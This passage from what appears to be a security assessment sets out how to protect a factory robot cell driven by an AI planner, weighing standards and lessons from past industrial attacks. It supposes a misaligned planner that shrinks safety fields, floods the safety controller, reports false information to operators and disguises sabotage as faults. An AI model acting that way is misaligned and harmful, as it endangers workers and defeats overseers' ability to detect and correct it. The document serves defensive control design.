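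The assessor therefore has to invent several rules. Because the vendor can replace the model overnight, the safest choice is to give any frontier model the top capability score, so that an update can't raise the grade. A planner without memory probably has a shorter window than one that keeps notes if the attack takes days to prepare. But changing the tool centre point takes one instruction, so the assessor shouldn't reduce the score for lack of memory in this example. If the planner has several routes to the same setting, the assessor should rate the easiest one, since a capable planner can try them all.

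The gap is understandable because EN 50742 should suit products "from cordless screwdrivers to machine tools", as *Combating vulnerabilities with standards* puts it, an article from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. According to IBF Solutions, more examples are being prepared for later editions. Until one covers a machine that takes its commands from an AI model, two competent assessors could give the same cell different grades, so each should record the reasons for every score.

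### Approach A or approach B

Both approaches start with the same threat assessment. Approach A adds the graded measures above. Approach B requires the development process in IEC 62443-4-1 and selected requirements from parts 3-3 and 4-2. CENELEC allows either, but the choice affects how well the result covers a planner.

| Point | Approach A | Approach B |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a stronger attacker | The grade rises | The listed security levels stay the same |
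| Identifying software | Required from SRSL1, with unique identities at SRSL3 | Required for components, but missing from the system list |
| Least privilege | Specific privileges at SRSL3 | Required for all machinery components |
| Floods of messages | No listed measure | Denial-of-service protection and resource management |
| Network separation | No listed measure beyond protecting interfaces | Network segmentation at level 1 |

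Approach B's main weakness is its fixed levels. For whole machines, CENELEC sets a capability of SL 2 for authentication, use control, integrity and availability, SL 1 for restricted data flow and response to events, and nothing for confidentiality. SL 2 assumes an attacker with far less skill than a frontier model. The levels are also below the targets for the example cell's safety zone under five of the seven headings, so an integrator could satisfy the tables and still fall short of its own risk assessment.

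The draft offers a way around this by allowing the threat assessment to concentrate on threats that the minimum measures don't cover. A planner with permanent access is a clear example, and the integrator can add measures for it on top of approach B.

Approach B covers attacks in which the planner floods the safety controller with traffic. Such an attack doesn't need to change any data, and none of the measures listed under approach A deals with it directly. Approach B also covers components that perform both safety and ordinary functions, so if the speed monitoring runs inside the robot controller, the requirements apply to the controller that holds the planner's account. The least-privilege requirement remains in place because the draft cites the 2019 edition of part 4-2. The proposed amendment that deletes the separate clause on least privilege wouldn't change this unless CENELEC updates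 the reference.

An integrator that already develops its products under part 4-1 should take approach B and keep its own higher targets. Approach A is the better choice for a small firm without such a process, because setting one up for a few robot cells would cost a lot and the graded measures account for the planner's access without one. The firm should also limit traffic to the safety controller and test the limit with the edge computer sending as much as it can.

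### What the logs could show after an incident

The draft requires a tracing log of interventions that affect the safety-related control system. The log covers changes to safety settings, safety software, operator-screen settings that can create hazards, and software that displays safety instructions. Under approach A, a record needs only the type of intervention and information that lets investigators put events in order. The log must also record its own deletion.

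This minimum doesn't include the name of the account that made the change. If someone gets hurt after the planner shrinks the scanner field, the log could show that a safety setting changed at 10:00 but not whether the planner or a technician changed it.

| Event | Minimum record under approach A | What investigators would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Planner changes the scanner field | A safety setting changed, with a time or counter value | The account, and the old and new values |
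| Planner tries to change it and fails | None | The attempt and the reason it failed |
| Planner triggers repeated protective stops | None | The number of stops and the commands before them |
| Planner drops a casting | None | The command, the order and the state of the cell |

The missing record of failed attempts is the most serious gap, because those attempts might be the only warning before one succeeds. CENELEC exempts interventions that don't change the listed data, presumably to keep the log small. Approach B handles this better because the event records in part 4-2 include the source and the result. The command gateway's log can supply the rest.

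The storage rules could also be misread as allowing a log to keep only the latest change. One sentence sets a minimum of the last intervention of each type, while the next requires records of each intervention for at least five years. Suppose the planner shrinks the field at 10:00, the arm hits someone at 10:20, and the planner restores the field at 10:25. A log that keeps only the last change would show the field being restored but not the earlier reduction. The integrator should specify that records of every change be kept for five years.

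For time stamps, the draft accepts a boot count or a running counter in place of a clock, but investigators can't easily match entry 4,812 in the safety controller's log with a gateway command sent at 10:19:58. A log server that adds the time to each record on arrival solves this, and CENELEC permits storage outside the machine. Where digital records aren't reasonably practicable, the draft relies on physical evidence instead, such as a broken seal, which is useless against a planner that works only through the network.

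The log is required only from the day the machine enters service, so it might miss changes made during commissioning. Before handover, the integrator should compare every safety setting with the approved values and sign the result. Otherwise a scanner field that the planner shrank in the workshop would look like the original setting.

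## Checking the assessment against past attacks from trusted positions

Much of the assessment rests on conjecture about what a planner might do. Past attacks on industrial equipment offer a partial test, particularly those in which somebody used commands, tools or passwords that the plant trusted. Few of the attackers were insiders at the time, because they had left their jobs or were using other people's credentials. The comparison is limited because a plant can cut off a former employee without losing anything, while the planner needs its access to work.

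### Attacks that engineers took for faults

Maroochy Shire, a district in Queensland, Australia, controlled 142 sewage pumping stations by radio. Vitek Boden supervised the system's installation for a contractor, Hunter Watertech, until he resigned in December 1999. The council then turned him down for a job. According to Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, he drove around the district with stolen radio equipment at least 46 times between late February and 23 April 2000, sending commands that the stations accepted as genuine. Pumps did not run when they should have, alarms failed to reach the central computer, and 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks and rivers.

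At first, the people running the system blamed installation errors. Hunter Watertech reinstalled the software, but the pump settings kept changing, and the system had no log to show why. Idaho National Laboratory's *Insider Attack on the Maroochy Shire Sewerage Control System in 2000* (2022) dates the first faults to late January and the engineers' confirmation of human interference to 16 March. Abrams and Weiss date the first faults to 9 February, still five weeks before that confirmation.

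The false messages carried the address of pumping station 14, so the contractor's investigator gave the real station a new number. Any message that still arrived from "14" then had to be false. The intruder soon switched to another address. Police, who by then suspected Boden, stopped his car on 23 April and found the equipment inside.

Even then, Boden disputed the cause of some messages, arguing that they could have come from malfunctions or the council's own staff. Identical messages had arrived from three addresses on one day, and the prosecution attributed only one of them to him. Engineers testified that the others came from people trying to repair the damage. Queensland Judgments, a database of court decisions, records that he was sentenced to two years in prison and that an appeal court set aside six of his 30 convictions in 2002.

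A wrong diagnosis allowed an attack on the Petro Rabigh refinery in Saudi Arabia to continue. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022), the attackers got in through a poorly configured firewall by May 2017, stole administrators' credentials and reached the workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers. On 2 June their malware, TRITON, accidentally shut one controller down. Engineers diagnosed a mechanical failure, and the refinery restarted after a week with the attackers still in its network. On 4 August six safety controllers shut the plant down again, and investigators found the malware. The second stoppage cost about $938,000 in revenue.

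Nobody was hurt at the refinery, though this owed little to its staff. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the August shutdown to bugs in the malware. The controllers detected a mismatch between the code on their redundant processors and went to a safe state. A US indictment, summarised in the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, alleges that the attackers meant the plant to run unsafely while appearing normal.

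Stuxnet, the malware aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, stayed hidden much longer. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) distinguishes two versions. The earlier one could enter through an infected project file that engineers opened in the controller vendor's own software. It took over the system that protected centrifuges from excess pressure, and during an attack it replayed 21 seconds of normal sensor readings to the control room. The later version changed the centrifuges' speed and, contrary to most accounts, did not replay any readings. It suspended the ordinary control program, so any display that took its values from the controller would have stayed at the last normal reading.

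The plant's poor reliability helped hide the attack. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* reports that up to ten percent of the centrifuges could fail in a normal year. One controller of the protection system served up to 984 centrifuges, so its operators could expect one to break about every four days without any attack. The institute found that a major problem affected at least 11 groups of centrifuges between November 2009 and late January 2010, but Langner cautions that this could have had a cause other than the attack.

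In all three cases, engineers looked for a fault because faults were common. Sabotage by a misaligned planner would be even easier to mistake for a fault, since everyone in the pump factory expects the planner to drop a casting now and then.

### A dismissed administrator

Brian Johnson was a systems administrator at Georgia-Pacific's paper mill in Port Hudson, Louisiana. The company dismissed him on 14 February 2014 and had him escorted from the site, according to SecurityWeek's *Former Sysadmin Sentenced to Prison for Hacking Industrial Facility*. The first attack came a few hours later, according to an FBI affidavit cited by the US Department of Justice. Global Paper Money's *Revenge hacker gets 34 months in prison* reports that he worked from home, damaged the control and quality systems for making paper towels, and continued until investigators searched his house on 28 February. The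 judge sentenced him to 34 months in prison and ordered him to repay $1,134,828.

International Business Times reports that Johnson used his employee account. If so, USER 1.2, the IEC 62443-2-1 requirement on removing user identities, would have mattered most. But deleting that account might not have been enough, because administrators often know other people's passwords.

### An attack that may have been a typing error

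On 5 February 2021, an operator at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, watched the cursor move on his screen as a remote user raised the sodium hydroxide setting from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. He immediately set it back. The change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the drinking water. *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, 2021), published three days later, called this an unlawful intrusion by an unknown suspect. *Remote Access Attack on Oldsmar Water Treatment Facility 2021* (Idaho National Laboratory, 2022) still treated it as an attack almost two years after the event.

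CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* later reported that the FBI could not confirm a targeted intrusion. The former city manager blamed the employee who had raised the alarm. WaterISAC, an information-sharing body for the water industry, had suggested early on that an authorised user might have meant to enter 110 or 111 and left the old zeros in place. Typing 111 in front of the two zeros in 100 gives 11,100. The sheriff's case was still open in 2023.

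Plant staff shared usernames and passwords, so even a perfect login record might not have shown who changed the setting. A limit on how much it could change in one step would have stopped the change whether it was an attack or a mistake. The plant allowed a wide range because its groundwater varied, so a fixed maximum alone might have been too high.

| Case | Position | Function misused | Duration | Harm | What ended or exposed it |
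|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy Shire, 2000 | Contractor's former site supervisor | Radio commands to pumps and alarms | Five to seven weeks before engineers confirmed interference | 800,000 litres of sewage spilled | Police stopped his car |
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Outsiders using trusted engineering software | Programming of controllers | About three years from the first known sample to discovery | Probably broken centrifuges, number uncertain | An antivirus company came across it |
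| TRITON, 2017 | Outsiders with stolen administrator credentials | Programming of safety controllers | At least 90 days from entry to the August shutdown | Two shutdowns | Bugs in the malware |
| Georgia-Pacific, 2014 | Dismissed systems administrator | Remote access to the mill's computers | Two weeks of attacks | $1.1 million in damage | Search of his house |
| Oldsmar, 2021 | Unknown, perhaps an authorised user | Remote change to a chemical setting | Minutes | None | An operator reversed it |

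### What carries over to a planner

The use of valid commands carries over almost unchanged from past attacks to an AI planner. Boden's commands worked on Maroochy's pumps because his messages had the right form and came from an accepted address. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023), of the security company Mandiant, report that in late 2022 a Russia-linked group probably tripped a Ukrainian substation's circuit breakers by using functions already present in the victim's system, a technique called "living off the land". A scanner that looks for malicious files is little help against this technique, or against a planner that uses a valid command to open the gripper at the wrong moment.

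Knowledge of the process also matters. Witnesses at Boden's trial said the intruder knew the system better than the council's own technical staff probably did. The planner starts with less knowledge, but it learns what the cell does by running it, and it could also learn from documents people write. After the August shutdown, the TRITON attackers broke into a file server again to find out how the refinery had responded. The pump company should therefore keep incident reports, gateway rules and the safety file where the planner can't read them, and nobody should paste them into its instructions, even to help it avoid repeating a problem.

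A planner could show operators false information more easily than Stuxnet did. Stuxnet had to interfere with a controller, whereas the planner's normal work includes reporting what it has done. Langner points out that staff at Natanz could have heard the centrifuges slow down and speed up if they had taken off their ear protection. The cell needs a similar sign that doesn't pass through the planner, such as the lamp that the safety controller operates.

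In both TRITON and Stuxnet, the malware reached the controllers through the tools that engineers used to program them. A planner without an account on the safety controller could still reach it through a technician's laptop or a backup of the controller's settings.

### What does not carry over

Boden and Johnson both had grievances that their former employers knew about. An AI planner has no workplace grievance for anyone to notice, so the closest thing to a warning may be a change of model.

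It is harder to judge how much protection the fear of punishment gives. That fear didn't stop either man, but case histories leave out the people it did stop. These histories therefore probably understate how much protection a factory loses when it gives a technician's access to an AI planner, which can't be imprisoned.

A human attacker also needs more time than the planner. Boden made 46 trips in eight weeks, while the planner sends about 7,200 commands in an eight-hour shift without leaving the cell. The monthly review of the planner's rights would be far too slow to interrupt an attack.

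Using copies of one planner also concentrates the risk in fewer years. Suppose 200 factories each employ one technician with an independent 1% chance per year of turning against the plant. On average, two factories will be attacked each year. If the factories instead all use the same planner, with a 1% chance per year that an update gives it a harmful aim, the long-run average is the same, but all 200 factories will have the problem at once in about one year out of 100.

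That is an extreme case, because copies that receive different work orders may not behave alike. Even so, a long period without incidents across many sites is weaker evidence for a planner than for a group of technicians. An integrator could also need to visit far more cells in one week than it has staff for. But one factory's report can warn all the others, and the vendor can withdraw the model everywhere.

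The biggest difference in the operators' favour is that the planner depends on hardware they control. Boden had his own laptop, radio and car, so the council couldn't shut down his equipment and the police had to find him. A technician can unplug the planner's edge computer in seconds. But that wouldn't reverse a change the planner had already made to a safety setting, or remove a program it had left on another device. Stuxnet's attack routines, for example, ran on the controllers themselves.

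### Running the controls against each pattern

The controls chosen for the cell would stop a good deal of this. They also have some gaps that the earlier steps missed.

| Pattern | What would probably work | What would fail | Requirement that matters most | Change to the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy | Unique keys for devices and software | The identity check, if the planner sends the command itself or somebody steals a device with a valid key | SR 1.2 RE 1 (unique identification), then state-based limits | Cancel the key of any missing device at once |
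| Stuxnet | Separate planner and safety zones | A technician's laptop that visits both zones | ZCR 3.4 (temporarily connected devices) | Keep one laptop for the safety controller only |
| TRITON | Firewall between the zones | Remote maintenance of the safety controller, and a checksum that altered firmware can falsify | ZCR 3.3 (separate safety assets) | Make safety changes on site, with a key switch |
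| Georgia-Pacific | Suspending the planner's account | Passwords and scripts left on the edge computer | USER 1.2 (removing identities) | Erase the computer and replace every credential it held |
| Oldsmar | Range limits | Shared logins, and an operator as the main protection | SR 3.5 (input validation) and SR 2.12 (who acted) | Personal accounts, and a minimum field size in the safety controller |

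The laptop is the easiest gap to overlook because a drawing can show it in its own zone even if it connects to the edge computer one day and the safety controller the next. The FBI advises that engineering workstations for safety systems should never connect to any other network. A second laptop used only for the safety controller would cost little compared with a robot cell.

The same advice means the integrator should remove the cell's remote link to the safety controller, which the assessment had kept and protected with a second login factor. The integrator should keep remote access for the other equipment. Technicians will then have to travel to change a scanner field, but they should rarely need to. A physical key switch, with an alarm while it is in the programming position, prevents changes at other times.

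The settings checksum is also weaker than it looked. TRITON changed the firmware in the safety controllers' memory, and a controller with altered firmware could report the expected checksum while ignoring the scanner. Redundant processors can detect a change if their copies differ, as they did at the refinery, but not if an attacker changes both copies in the same way. The pump company should therefore also test the stop physically, by putting a dummy in the inner field and measuring where the arm comes to rest. The tests should take place at irregular times, because altered software could behave correctly during a test it can predict.

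The Maroochy attack also shows a limit of the command gateway. Part of the harm came from pumps that didn't run, and a gateway that refuses bad commands can't supply missing ones. The same gateway would therefore protect a sewage plant much less well than the robot cell, where an arm at rest with a closed gripper is fairly safe and a planner that does nothing mainly reduces production.

The operator at Oldsmar had at least a day to correct the setting. If somebody shrinks the scanner's inner field from 1.5 metres to 0.5, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second crosses the lost metre in about 0.6 seconds. That is too fast for someone watching a screen to prevent an injury, so the safety controller has to reject any field below a fixed minimum, no matter who requests it or why.

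No control in the table deals with the wrong diagnosis at Petro Rabigh. After an unexplained safety stop, the pump company should run the cell on its stored program with the planner disconnected before deciding that the cause was mechanical. Suppose the planner's work had been producing three unexplained stops per shift on average, at random times. If the planner had nothing to do with them, the chance of a shift without any would be

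e⁻³ ≈ 0.05

and the chance of two such shifts in a row would be about 0.0025. Two quiet shifts would therefore point strongly to the planner or to the particular movements it chose, though not to its motive. Continued stops wouldn't clear it, because its earlier changes might still be causing them. In Maroochy, the number of faults didn't return to normal until October, six months after Boden's arrest.
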